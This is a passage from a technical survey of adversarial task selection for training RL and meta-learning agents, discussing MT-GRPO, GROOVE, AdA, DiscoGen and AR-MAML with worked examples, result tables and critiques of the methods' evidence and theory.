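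If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, each reward equals the group average and the question contributes no gradient. This causes two problems for adversarial weights. First, GRPO's objective can be zero both for a task the model has mastered and for one it always fails, so it can't be used to identify which task needs more training. Ramesh and colleagues use the actual rewards instead. Second, the weights may have little effect. Suppose two tasks each supply half the questions in a batch of 100, but 80 per cent of the first task's questions and 20 per cent of the second's produce no gradient. The first task then contributes 10 useful questions and the second 40, so the intended equal split becomes 20 to 80.

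MT-GRPO discards the useless questions and draws replacements until each task has its intended share or a fixed budget runs out. To save rounds, it draws more questions from tasks that lose many. In the example, it would multiply the first task's share by 5 and the second's by 1.25 before rebalancing.

The simplest version of MT-GRPO changes the weights by the softmax rule from the three-task example. In practice it collapsed as that example suggests: nearly all the weight jumped to the current worst task and stayed there until another became worse, while one task got almost no training after the first steps. Ramesh and colleagues therefore replaced the return in the rule with

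$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k$$

where $I_k$ is the latest change in the task's GRPO objective and $\lambda$ sets how much the level of reward matters. Tasks gain weight if they have low rewards or have stopped improving.

This steadies the weights but still favors the hopeless task. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and improvement measured in success rates for simplicity, the scores after the first update are 0.18 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.02 for C. The lowest score gains weight, so C still comes first, and B comes last because it is the only task improving. The rule favors stuck tasks whether or not more practice would help them. This may not matter much when every task in the mix can improve.

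The first experiment trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on three kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the model combines numbers to reach a target. In Zebra puzzles, it works out who owns what from a list of clues, and in the ARC tasks, it infers a rule from three examples. The strongest baseline was DAPO, a version of GRPO that also discards useless questions but draws evenly from all tasks. DAPO kept training the model on Countdown after it had become good at it, while MT-GRPO shifted training to the puzzles the model was worse at. MT-GRPO's accuracy on the worst task was at least 6 percentage points higher than every baseline's, and its average accuracy was no lower. It also reached 50 per cent accuracy on the worst task in half as many training steps.

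A second experiment used easy, medium and hard versions of each puzzle as nine tasks. With $\lambda = 1.2$, worst-task accuracy was 46.3 per cent, 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Training on one kind of puzzle after another reached 41.1 per cent at best, and the model tended to forget the earlier kinds. In this experiment, raising $\lambda$ lowered the average accuracy. With a small $\lambda$, the model did better than DAPO on the hard versions and worse on the easy ones.

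The lead over GRPO is too large to be chance, but the lead over DAPO is less certain. With 200 test questions per task and an accuracy near 46 per cent, a single score has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, so a 6-point gap on one task could shrink considerably with new questions. A third experiment makes the result more credible. On a mix of mathematics, ARC puzzles and science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO reached 25.0 per cent on its worst task, ARC, after 13.3 hours. MT-GRPO reached the same level in about 5.5 hours and finished 12.6 points higher.

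All these scores come from new questions on the training tasks. Ramesh and colleagues leave robustness to other tasks for future work. They also rely on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum reaches its target. If a flawed reward scored answers on a task too low, the adversary would give that task more training, as if the model were weak at it.

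## 2023 to 2026: generated environments for agents that learn how to learn

MAML learns the weights from which training starts, but a person still writes the rule that turns experience into new weights. Some researchers train that rule too, so an adversary should look for environments where the rule trains agents badly. Suppose the best possible score in each of two mazes is 0.9. An untrained agent scores 0.1 in the first and 0.4 in the second. After training with the current rule, it scores 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second. An adversary that tested the untrained agent would choose the first maze, although the rule already works perfectly there. The second maze is more useful for improving the rule, because the trained agent still scores well below 0.9 in it.

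### A learned update rule

Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, trained a learning rule on environments selected by regret. Their method, GROOVE, takes its rule from Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) (Oh and colleagues, 2020) and changes only the choice of training environments.

The LPG rule is a recurrent network. It reads a stretch of the agent's experience backwards, so its output for each step depends on what happened afterwards. Its inputs at each step are the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, the discount factor, the probability that the agent gave to the action it took, and the agent's prediction vectors $y$ for the current and next states. The network outputs two targets, $\hat\pi$ and $\hat y$, and the agent's weights $\theta$ change by

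$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s) \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(y_\theta \,\|\, \hat y)$$

The first term makes the action more likely if $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm, this number comes from a formula written by a person. The second term moves the agent's prediction towards $\hat y$. Ordinarily, $y$ would be the expected return, but here nobody specifies what it means, and training determines what is worth predicting.

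The rule never receives an image or the name of an action, so it can train both a lookup table on a small grid and a large network on an Atari game.

### Regret of a learning algorithm

Let $\eta$ be the parameters of the rule and $\psi$ those of a level. An agent starts in the level with random weights and trains for a fixed lifetime. Write $V_\psi(\eta)$ for its expected return at the end. The regret of the rule on that level is

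$$\text{Regret}(\eta,\psi) = \max_{\eta'} V_\psi(\eta') - V_\psi(\eta)$$

Regret is measured against the best rule for the level, not the best policy. If no rule can learn the level within the lifetime, regret is zero even if a perfect policy exists.

Nobody knows the best rule for each level, so Jackson and colleagues use a substitute that they call algorithmic regret. They train a second agent on the same level with A2C, a standard hand-written algorithm, and calculate

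$$V_\psi(\text{A2C}) - V_\psi(\eta)$$

PAIRED's antagonist keeps learning from one level to the next, and Mediratta and colleagues found that it can get so far ahead that the protagonist never catches up. The A2C agent starts from scratch on every level, so the standard of comparison stays the same throughout training.

### How GROOVE selects levels

The training levels are small grid worlds from a family that a person defines. They differ in size, walls, starting position and episode length, and contain objects with different rewards. Some objects reappear after the agent collects them, and others end the episode. As with PAIRED's mazes, random levels seldom require difficult exploration.

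GROOVE trains no generator. It draws random levels and keeps the ones with the highest algorithmic regret, as PLR does for ordinary agents. The loop runs 512 lifetimes in parallel, each as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a level, either a new random one or, about half the time, one from a buffer of 4,000 high-regret levels. It starts an agent there with random weights.
2. The agent plays, and the current rule updates its weights five times.
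3. The algorithm calculates how a change to the rule would have affected the updated agent's return. It combines these gradients across all lifetimes and adjusts the rule.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the lifetime ends. The algorithm then compares the finished agent with its A2C counterpart and enters the level and its score in the buffer.

The gradient in step 3 covers only five updates, while the regret in step 4 depends on the whole lifetime. A level can therefore enter the buffer because of slow learning that isn't obvious within any five updates. The method relies on many small improvements to the rule adding up to a better final agent.

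### Does the choice of levels matter?

Jackson and colleagues first studied this question with plain LPG. They trained it on different numbers of random grid levels and tested the resulting rules on Min-Atar, a set of simplified Atari games. Training on more random levels gave better results, but five levels that Oh and colleagues had designed by hand worked better than 64 random ones. The hand-designed levels emphasise delayed rewards and chance events.

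They then tested whether selecting levels by regret could replace designing them by hand. They trained an LPG rule to convergence, scored 10,000 unseen levels by algorithmic regret, and trained a new rule on the highest-scoring ones. On average, this rule did better than one trained on the same number of random levels, and it matched or beat the rule trained on the five hand-designed levels. The advantage over random levels shrank as the sets grew, partly because larger sets include lower-scoring levels (a set of 1,024 is about a tenth of the 10,000).

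The main experiment compared GROOVE, which selects levels throughout training, with LPG on random levels. Both had trained only on grid worlds.

| Test | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen grid worlds | 10 | GROOVE better on the lower-scoring half of levels, about equal on the rest |
| Atari, 57 games | 5 | GROOVE ahead on 39, LPG on 17, one tie |
| Procgen, 4 games with generated levels | 5 | GROOVE ahead on 2, LPG on 1, one tie |

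The grid-world result comes closest to testing worst-case performance. LPG scored below 75 per cent of A2C's return on nearly three times as many levels as GROOVE. However, this measure favours GROOVE, because GROOVE's training levels were also selected using the gap to A2C.

Atari is a harder and more independent test because the games look nothing like the training levels. A lead on 39 games is good evidence that selection helped, but 57 separate experiments would give stronger evidence. Each method used the same five learned rules on every game, so one unusually good rule would raise its scores on many of them. Both methods did worse than the best hand-written algorithms. The Procgen result adds little because it covers only four games, which Jackson and colleagues chose because A2C could learn them.

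The comparison is otherwise well controlled. GROOVE and LPG use the same kind of rule, and Jackson and colleagues tuned the shared settings for LPG before reusing them in GROOVE, so the tuning favoured LPG if it favoured either method.

### Changing the score and the reference

An ablation further isolates the effect of level selection by changing only how GROOVE scores levels. If every level gets the same score, the method is equivalent to LPG with random levels. Over ten runs on four Min-Atar games, algorithmic regret gave the highest mean return on every game and significantly beat uniform scoring on at least two. Two scores based on the agent's value predictions significantly beat uniform scoring on only one game. A score that works for training one policy may therefore be a poor choice for training a learning rule.

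The most surprising loser was exact regret against the optimal policy, which can be calculated on a grid. Algorithmic regret beat it significantly on all four games. An invented example shows how this could happen:

| Level | Learned rule | A2C | Best policy | Regret against A2C | Regret against best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
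| Long maze | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The rule appears to fail worst in the long maze when it is compared with the optimal policy, which needs no time to learn. But perhaps no algorithm could learn that maze in one lifetime. At least one algorithm can learn the short maze, because A2C succeeds there. Jackson and colleagues suspect that this explains their result.

A2C gave better results than PPO as the reference on all four games, and both did better than a random agent or an expert. With a random agent as the reference, the score depends mostly on how low the learned rule's own return is, so the adversary comes close to simply minimising return.

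PPO's poorer result as a reference is harder to explain. PPO itself did worse than A2C on the grid worlds, particularly the difficult ones, so it may have missed levels where the learned rule had room to improve. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the LPG rule can represent A2C but not PPO, which reuses its data in small batches and limits the size of each policy change. PPO might therefore pick out levels that the LPG rule cannot master. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Either way, anyone applying the method to another kind of rule would have to look for a suitable reference again.

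A2C also limits what the adversary can find. In the example, the long maze has a regret of zero and gets no extra practice, even if a better exploration rule could solve it. When the learned rule outperforms A2C, the score turns negative. The ranking then favours levels where the lead is smallest, which may be levels where no algorithm can do much better. Taking the best result from several hand-written algorithms would reduce both problems but would require another learning run for each algorithm.

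### A learning run for every score

PAIRED scores a maze after a few episodes of at most 250 steps, while GROOVE can score a level only after an agent's whole training lifetime. For the grid worlds, Jackson and colleagues list 2,500 training steps per agent, 20 interactions per update and 64 parallel copies of each level. If a training step is one such update in every copy, a lifetime takes 3.2 million interactions, and the A2C agent needs another 3.2 million.

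Only the A2C run requires extra computation, because the rule learns from the first agent's lifetime anyway. But the delay makes the score less accurate, because the rule changes after every five updates and about 500 successive versions have trained the agent by the end of its lifetime. The level's score reflects this mixture of versions and becomes more outdated while the level waits in the buffer.

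The computation required also explains why GROOVE selects from random levels. A generator like PAIRED's would have to learn from a reward that arrives only once per lifetime. Jackson and colleagues could train a rule in three hours on one graphics processor with their own fast grid simulator. In a simulator running 1,000 steps a second, a single lifetime of 3.2 million steps would take almost an hour. They acknowledge that results from such simple levels may not carry over to more complex ones.

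### Task selection for an adaptive agent

A learning run is much shorter when the agent learns through its memory. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained AdA, a recurrent agent of the RL² kind with a large Transformer as its memory. During training, AdA gets one to six trials at each task. Each trial has at most 300 steps, so a complete learning run takes at most 1,800.

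AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world where each task combines a landscape, a goal and hidden rules about objects. In one task, the agent has to hold a black cube, but there is no black cube at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from other objects, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. The agent has to use the early trials to experiment and the later ones to apply what it found. Bauer and colleagues generated a pool of 25 billion tasks in advance and compared two ways of selecting tasks from it.

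The first, no-op filtering, runs the agent and a policy that does nothing ten times each on a candidate task. It accepts the task if the agent's scores vary, differ enough from those of the idle policy, and are high in no more than five of the ten runs. This removes tasks that the agent has mastered and tasks where its actions don't affect the score. The filter doesn't rank the remaining tasks, so it doesn't prioritize the agent's weakest ones.

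Each of those runs also consists of a single trial, so the filter measures only the agent's first attempt and can't detect improvement over later trials. If the agent always scored zero on the first trial but succeeded from the second onwards, the filter would reject the task because the first-trial scores never vary.

The second method is a version of PLR. It keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the highest prediction error and trains only on tasks from there. At each step, the error is

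$$\big|\,r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t\,\big|$$

where $V_t$ is the return that the agent expects from step $t$. The score is the average error over the last trial, adjusted for the number of trials. Bauer and colleagues found that the last trial worked better than the first or the average of all trials. In early trials, the agent is still exploring, and a surprise is no sign of a bad policy. An agent that is still surprised in the last trial has probably not learned the task.

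This comes closer to measuring where the agent learns badly, but prediction error is not regret. If a task gave a reward of 1 or 0 at random with equal probability, a well-informed agent would expect 0.5 and be wrong by 0.5 every time, even though no policy could do better. An agent that always failed a task and had learned to expect failure would have no prediction error, however much it could improve. PLR therefore favours tasks whose outcome the agent cannot yet predict, which are often tasks it is partway through learning. Both methods are adversarial only in a weak sense, because they select tasks that are usefully difficult rather than those where the agent fails worst.

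### Selection, model size and the number of tasks

Both methods clearly beat uniform sampling on new tasks from the same family, on the first trial and after adaptation. PLR also did better than no-op filtering, and its lead was larger when the agent had more trials. That fits the fact that only PLR's score measures performance after adaptation. PLR kept its lead when Bauer and colleagues measured training by computation instead of steps, except early in training, when no-op filtering was slightly ahead.

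They ran each version once, reasoning that AdA's results vary little between runs. They report this comparison as the median score over tasks, which doesn't show whether either method helped on the hardest tasks.

For model size and the number of tasks, they also report the 20th percentile, the score that the agent reaches or exceeds on four fifths of test tasks. Increasing the Transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters raised the median and especially the 20th percentile. Increasing the task pool from 200 million to 25 billion tasks also helped, especially for the larger of two models.

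Larger models did better only under some conditions. The 265-million-parameter model did much worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch, and overtook it only when a trained teacher guided the larger model's first 4 billion steps. When every task took place in an empty room, models with more than 42 million Transformer parameters did worse than smaller ones. With varied landscapes, performance was still improving at 75 million, the largest size in that comparison.

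Each of these comparisons used a single selection method for all its models, either PLR (in the test with and without a teacher) or no-op filtering (in the others). They therefore do not show whether selection matters more than model size, or whether selection helps larger models less. Testing this would require training small and large models both with and without selection. The full training run took about five weeks on 64 specialised processors, so few groups could repeat it in several versions.

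Selection also depends on which tasks the pool contains. Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks, and both generally improved with more trials. In one task that people could solve but AdA could not, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so a selection method would have had few examples to choose from.

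### DiscoGen: generated tasks in algorithm discovery

LPG adjusts the parameters of an update rule whose form is fixed. A language-model agent can instead write a new algorithm as code, and researchers can try to make the agent better at this. This involves three levels of learning: an algorithm trains a model, the agent improves the algorithm, and an outer process improves the agent. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator of tasks for the outermost level.

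DiscoGen generates tasks in 14 fields, including reinforcement learning, image classification and environment design itself. Each task specifies which parts of a program the agent may rewrite, such as the loss function or the network. It also specifies which datasets or environments are for development and which are for the final test. The agent never sees the test set, so it cannot succeed by fitting its algorithm to the development data.

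About 99 billion tasks are possible, but this count overstates their variety. Each dataset can be used for development, for testing or not at all, so adding one roughly triples the count. Multi-agent reinforcement learning alone accounts for 98 per cent of the total, and the median field has about 60,000 tasks. Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing the field first and then a task within it.

The main training experiment changed only the prompt of an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the prompt thirty times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different random tasks. The table gives Elo ratings, which come from pairwise comparisons, as in chess, and higher ratings are better.

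| Tasks used for tuning | Familiar fields, development data | Familiar fields, test data | New fields, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

Ratings on the test data rose with the number of tasks, in both familiar and new fields. The gain in new fields is uncertain because the 95 per cent intervals for 1 and 30 tasks overlap. Ratings on the development data show no trend, so a benchmark without separate test data would not have shown the improvement.

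Goldie and colleagues drew the tasks at random, so none of this training was adversarial. They propose automatically selecting hard but learnable tasks as future work, and their results suggest that DiscoGen can vary difficulty smoothly enough to make this possible. In one reinforcement-learning field, they tried all 63 combinations of six editable parts with three language models from 2025. Every model succeeded less often as the number of editable parts increased. Starting from a working algorithm instead of an empty file raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 75 to 92 per cent on a set of quick tasks.

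DiscoGen's standard implementations could serve as a reference for estimating regret, as A2C does in GROOVE, but this might not work well at first. On tasks where the agent had to rewrite every part, the three models produced working programs in only 18 to 41 per cent of attempts. The failures were often due to syntax errors or code that fitted only the development data. If a broken program scored zero, these tasks would produce most of the largest regrets, and an adversary would keep choosing them even if the agent learned more from tasks with smaller regrets.

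The adversary would also have to consider how long each task takes. To score one task, the agent has to write and test an algorithm, then train new models with it on the test data. Goldie and colleagues note that the time per task can vary by orders of magnitude. If one task took ten hours and another took six minutes, the agent would have to learn as much from the first as from a hundred of the second for the first to be worth choosing.

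## 2024 to 2025: a learned generator of task distributions

DiscoGen can produce an enormous number of tasks, but it draws them at random. AR-MAML instead trains a network to produce the tasks that a MAML learner adapts to worst. *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* introduced the method for meta-learning in general. Only two of its experiments involve reinforcement learning. Most are supervised problems, where the learner fits a curve or predicts a pendulum's motion from a few examples.

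AdMRL moved a single task towards higher regret, whereas AR-MAML changes a whole distribution over task parameters. AR-MAML also needs only the learner's loss on each task, not a formula for the rewards.

### Stretching a simple distribution

The generator is a normalising flow, a network built from invertible steps that turns a simple distribution into a more complicated one. It takes points sampled from an original distribution $p_0$, such as goals spread evenly over a square, and moves each one to a new place.

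Suppose a task is a target speed, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A flow could squeeze the lower half of this range into the interval from 0 to 0.2 and stretch the upper half over the rest. Half of all tasks would then have speeds below 0.2. The density there would rise from 1 to 2.5, and above 0.2 it would fall to 0.625. Because each step is invertible, an algorithm can calculate the density of any task exactly:

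$$\log p_\psi(\tau) = \log p_0(u_0) - \sum_{m} \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g_m}{\partial u_{m-1}}\right|$$

Here $\psi$ are the generator's weights, $u_0$ is the starting point that the flow turns into task $\tau$, and $u_m$ is that point's position after step $g_m$. The determinant measures how much a step stretches the space around the point.

The experiments used a small flow with two layers acting on two task parameters. As the network is described, each layer stretches the plane by one factor on one side of a line and by another factor on the other side. Two such layers can turn a uniform distribution into one with at most four different densities, so the generator can pick out broad regions of hard tasks but not small pockets of them.

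### How far the distribution may shift

Write $\ell(\theta,\tau)$ for the learner's loss on task $\tau$ after adaptation. In reinforcement learning, this is the negative return. The game is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_\psi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\psi}\big[\ell(\theta,\tau)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(p_0\,\|\,p_\psi)\le\delta$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. DiAMetR limits its reweighting of existing tasks with the same divergence, but it adjusts the strength of the penalty during training to stay within the limit. AR-MAML uses a fixed penalty weight $\lambda$. After dropping the terms that do not depend on the learner or the generator, the objective becomes

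$$\min_\theta \; \max_\psi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\psi}\big[\ell(\theta,\tau)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_0}\big[\log p_\psi(\tau)\big]$$

The second term is the penalty, which stops the generator from excluding any task, as in DiAMetR. The limit $\delta$ is one of the dropped terms, so a person sets only $\lambda$, and the size of the actual shift depends on how much the losses differ.

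A discrete example shows the effect of $\lambda$. Suppose there are three equally likely tasks, on which the learner's losses are 1, 2 and 4. The generator chooses shares $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ that add up to 1, and maximises

$$q_1 + 2q_2 + 4q_3 + \frac{\lambda}{3}\big(\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \log q_3\big)$$

Setting the derivatives equal gives $q_i = \lambda / \big(3(\mu - \ell_i)\big)$, where $\mu$ is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. The table gives the rounded results.

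| Penalty weight | Share of task 1 | Share of task 2 | Share of task 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 2.49 |
| Original shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |

Without the penalty, the learner would practise only the third task. With a weight of 10, the mix hardly changes.

The right weight depends on the scale of the losses. If every loss were ten times as large, a weight of 10 would give the shares in the second row. Scale matters in reinforcement learning because returns can differ by orders of magnitude between environments. The generator also uses loss rather than regret, so it would still favor an impossible task.

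### Leader and follower

The researchers describe the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds to it, with the learner as leader and the generator as follower.

The order in which the learner and generator commit can change the outcome. Suppose the learner can choose between two sets of starting parameters. One has a loss of 1 on task A and 4 on task B, and the other has the reverse. If the learner commits first, the generator picks the task with the higher loss, which is 4. If the generator commits first, the learner picks the better parameters for that task, and the loss is 1. For neural networks, there is no guarantee that the two orders give the same result. Having the learner commit first suits the purpose of training, because a trained learner has to handle whatever tasks come up.

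A Stackelberg solution exists if the objective is continuous and both sets of parameters are closed and bounded, but finding one is intractable in general. AR-MAML therefore searches for a local solution, where the generator's distribution is the worst among similar distributions and the learner's parameters are chosen to account for how the generator would respond if they changed slightly.

### How the two players train

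AR-MAML alternates between the players:

1. The generator produces a batch of $K$ tasks.
2. For each task, the learner takes one gradient step on a first set of data. It then measures its loss on a second set.
3. The learner updates its starting parameters to lower the average of these losses, as in ordinary MAML.
4. After a set number of such rounds, the generator takes one step to raise the penalised loss.

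In step 4, the algorithm needs to know how a change in the generator's weights would affect the average loss. It cannot in general differentiate the loss with respect to the task, since a simulator may lie in between. It uses the score function instead, the same device that policy-gradient methods use for actions:

$$\nabla_\psi \approx \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \big(\ell_k - b\big)\,\nabla_\psi\log p_\psi(\tau_k) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \nabla_\psi\log p_\psi(\tau^0_k)$$

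The tasks $\tau_k$ come from the generator and the tasks $\tau^0_k$ from the original distribution. The baseline $b$ is the average loss in the batch. If a batch contains one of each task from the example, $b$ is 2.33, so the three tasks get factors of −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The step makes the third task more likely and the other two less likely. Without a baseline, the factors would be 1, 2 and 4, so the step would raise the probability of every task that happened to be in the batch, and it would take many batches for these accidental increases to cancel out. The last term pulls the generator back towards the original distribution by raising the probability of tasks sampled from it.

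The generator's update reuses losses the learner has already measured, so it needs no extra episodes. The pseudocode for this update writes the loss at the starting parameters instead of the adapted ones. This is probably shorthand, because the researchers explain elsewhere that the update needs the adapted parameters. If the code did use the unadapted loss, the generator would be trained to produce tasks where the starting parameters do badly, even though a MAML learner may adapt to those tasks well.

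The learner's update treats the generator as fixed. This gives the correct gradient for a leader only if the generator is already at its best response, which it is unlikely to reach by taking one step occasionally.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

The paper includes a theorem that the alternating updates converge to a local Stackelberg equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the objective is twice differentiable, that its second derivatives are bounded by $L$, and that both players' parameters stay in closed, bounded sets. It also requires $\Delta < 1/2$, where $\Delta$ depends on the learning rates and on the second derivatives at the equilibrium.

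This last condition appears to be impossible to meet. $\Delta$ is the larger of two expressions, one of which contains

$$(1+\beta L)^2$$

where $\beta$ is the generator's learning rate. This is at least 1. The expression has two other terms, and neither can bring it below 1 at an equilibrium, where the generator's objective cannot curve upwards. The problem comes from a crude step in the proof, which replaces the generator's curvature with the largest value it could have in either direction. A tighter bound might rescue the result. Even then, the proof treats the gradients as exact and approximates them by straight lines near the equilibrium, so it would say nothing about noisy training that starts far away.

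A separate theorem bounds how much the true loss on generated tasks can exceed the loss measured on a sample of $K$ tasks. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the bound scales as $K^{-3/8}$, so halving it takes more than six times as many tasks. The bound also grows quickly with how much the flow can distort distances. For example, with two layers and two task parameters, a flow whose layers can shrink distances by a factor of 2 multiplies the bound by $2^8 = 256$.

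### Fitting curves and predicting pendulums

In the main supervised test, the learner fits a sine wave $a\sin(x-b)$ from five points. The task parameters are the amplitude $a$, between 0.1 and 5, and the phase $b$, between 0 and $\pi$. In two other problems, the learner sees ten transitions from a single pendulum or a two-link one (the Acrobot) and predicts others. These tasks differ in the pendulums' masses or length. A random controller collected the data, so these are prediction problems with no reinforcement learning.

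The comparison included plain MAML and three robust versions of it that keep the original task distribution. TR-MAML minimises the loss on the worst task, DR-MAML minimises the average loss over the worst fraction of tasks, and DRO-MAML minimises the loss on the worst of several groups of tasks. The table gives the mean squared error on sine waves, averaged over five runs and the worst half of 500 test tasks, with a uniform original distribution.

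| Method | Original tasks | Generated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.858 | 0.883 |
| TR-MAML | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| DR-MAML | 0.793 | 0.836 |
| DRO-MAML | 0.816 | 0.826 |
| AR-MAML | 0.782 | 0.671 |

AR-MAML's error was 9 per cent lower than MAML's on original tasks and 24 per cent lower on generated ones. The generator doesn't depend on MAML. AR-CNP applies the same adversary to a learner that summarises the examples in a vector instead of taking gradient steps, and its results followed a similar pattern. It was clearly ahead on generated tasks, but its worst-half error on original tasks was 0.033, almost the same as the tail-average version's 0.034.

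On sine waves, the trained generator concentrated on amplitudes between 3 and 5 and phases between 0 and 1. The concentration on large amplitudes is partly an effect of scale, because doubling a wave's height quadruples the squared error for the same relative error. The phase range is more informative, since a person would have had no obvious reason to expect phase to matter. For the single pendulum, the generator produced fewer tasks with pendulums that were both heavy and long, or both light and short.

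### Tests on the method's own tasks

The generated test tasks come from the generator that AR-MAML trained with, so they resemble its latest training tasks, whereas for the other methods they are a shift away from the training distribution. AR-MAML could do well on them because it has trained on similar tasks, without being better prepared for a different shift.

The results on original tasks partly address this objection because there the other methods have the advantage. They trained on exactly that distribution, while AR-MAML trained on a distorted version of it. The table gives the worst-half errors on original tasks for all three problems, each with a uniform and a normal original distribution.

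| Problem | MAML | DR-MAML | AR-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, uniform | 0.858 | 0.793 | 0.782 |
| Sine waves, normal | 1.017 | 0.932 | 0.947 |
| Acrobot, uniform | 0.336 | 0.303 | 0.298 |
| Acrobot, normal | 0.321 | 0.316 | 0.301 |
| Pendulum, uniform | 0.799 | 0.744 | 0.733 |
| Pendulum, normal | 0.715 | 0.685 | 0.694 |

AR-MAML beat MAML in every case, by 3 to 11 per cent, so the adversary did more than specialise the learner in the adversary's tasks. AR-MAML's lead over DR-MAML mostly disappeared on this fairer test. It was better in four cases and worse in two, and the two methods were within 2 per cent of each other except on the Acrobot with a normal start. Here, the learned generator added little over a plain tail average of existing tasks.

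The generated tasks were also not always harder. With a normal starting distribution on sine waves, all five methods had lower errors on the generated tasks than on the original ones. MAML's worst-half error, for example, fell from 1.017 to 0.838. With a uniform starting distribution, AR-MAML's average error was 0.459 on the original tasks and 0.405 on the generated ones. A generator at its best response would not produce easier tasks, because it could raise the loss and remove the penalty by leaving every point where it was, which would nearly reproduce the original tasks. So the trained generator and learner were not at the equilibrium that the theory describes. Most likely, the learner had become good at the generated tasks and the generator had not yet shifted to different ones.

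Training a new generator against each frozen learner, as in RARL's test, would give stronger evidence. Testing every learner on tasks from all five generators would then show whether AR-MAML is robust to shifts from generators trained against other learners.

### When the generator collapses

The supervised experiments above used a penalty weight of 0.2. The researchers repeated the sine-wave test with weights of 0 and 0.1 and measured the entropy of the generated distributions. For a uniform distribution, entropy is the logarithm of the area covered, so exponentiating the difference between two entropies gives a ratio of effective areas. The table shows the spread of the generated tasks as a share of the original spread, calculated from the reported entropies.

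| Original distribution | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 56% | 75% | 76% |
| Normal | 0.8% | 44% | 82% |

Without a penalty, the generator produced tasks only in diagonal bands across the task space, and the learner failed badly on the original tasks. This is mode collapse, in which a generator produces a narrow set of outputs.

The diagonal shape probably comes from the generator's last step. To keep tasks within the permitted range, the published code rescales each batch to put the smallest value of each parameter at the lower limit and the largest at the upper limit. Every batch therefore reaches both ends of both ranges, and the generator cannot concentrate on a single task the way it does in the discrete example. The narrowest distribution it can easily produce is a line from one corner to another. This rescaling is a hidden restraint separate from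 the penalty, and a different implementation might collapse further.

### Two navigation problems

The meta-RL evidence is much more limited. In Point Robot, a point has to reach a goal in a 1-by-1 square. In Ant-Pos, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a position up to 3 units from the centre along each axis. In both problems, the task parameters are the goal's coordinates and the original distribution is uniform. The agent explores for 20 episodes, takes one gradient step, and then tries to collect as much reward as it can. Each method had four training runs on each problem, and each run lasted up to 500 rounds, with 20 tasks per round for the point and 40 for the robot.

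*Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* uses bar charts to show the average and worst-half returns for 100 original and 100 generated tasks. The researchers describe AR-MAML's advantage as similar to that in the supervised tests but give no numerical values from which to calculate its size.

They also set the penalty weight to 0 in these experiments, so the agents trained against the same kind of unrestrained generator that had ruined the sine-wave learner's performance on original tasks. The results therefore cannot show that the penalty, the method's main safeguard, helps in reinforcement learning. An additional Point Robot experiment suggests that it might, since returns on original tasks improved as the weight rose.

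The reward is also a problem because it is the negative squared distance to the goal. An Ant at the centre starts with a reward of −18 if the goal is in a corner and −1 if it is one unit away, however good its policy. A generator guided by returns will therefore tend to choose distant goals, even when the agent runs to them as fast as possible. For Point Robot, the researchers also scaled down the rewards in two corner regions to weaken the feedback there. Since the rewards are negative, this raises the returns, so the generator's objective may have favoured goals outside the regions where learning was hardest.

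### Known parameters and a chosen range

AR-MAML removes the need to guess which tasks are hard, but a person still has to supply the task parameters, their range and the original distribution, and choose the penalty weight, the generator's learning rate and the interval between its updates. The researchers recommend an original distribution broad enough to cover every scenario of interest, because the generator only shifts probability within the permitted range. They acknowledge that some problems, such as classifying images from a few examples, have no accessible task parameters.

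The parameters also have to be informative. For MPTS, which predicts losses instead of generating tasks, Wang and colleagues similarly require that the parameters reflect how difficult a task is and that the loss change smoothly with them. Goal coordinates meet this condition but arbitrary labels do not, and a flow that moved smoothly from one label to another would pass through values that represent no task. Every AR-MAML experiment used just two parameters, so it is unknown how well such a generator would work with ten or twenty.

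### From generating tasks to predicting their difficulty

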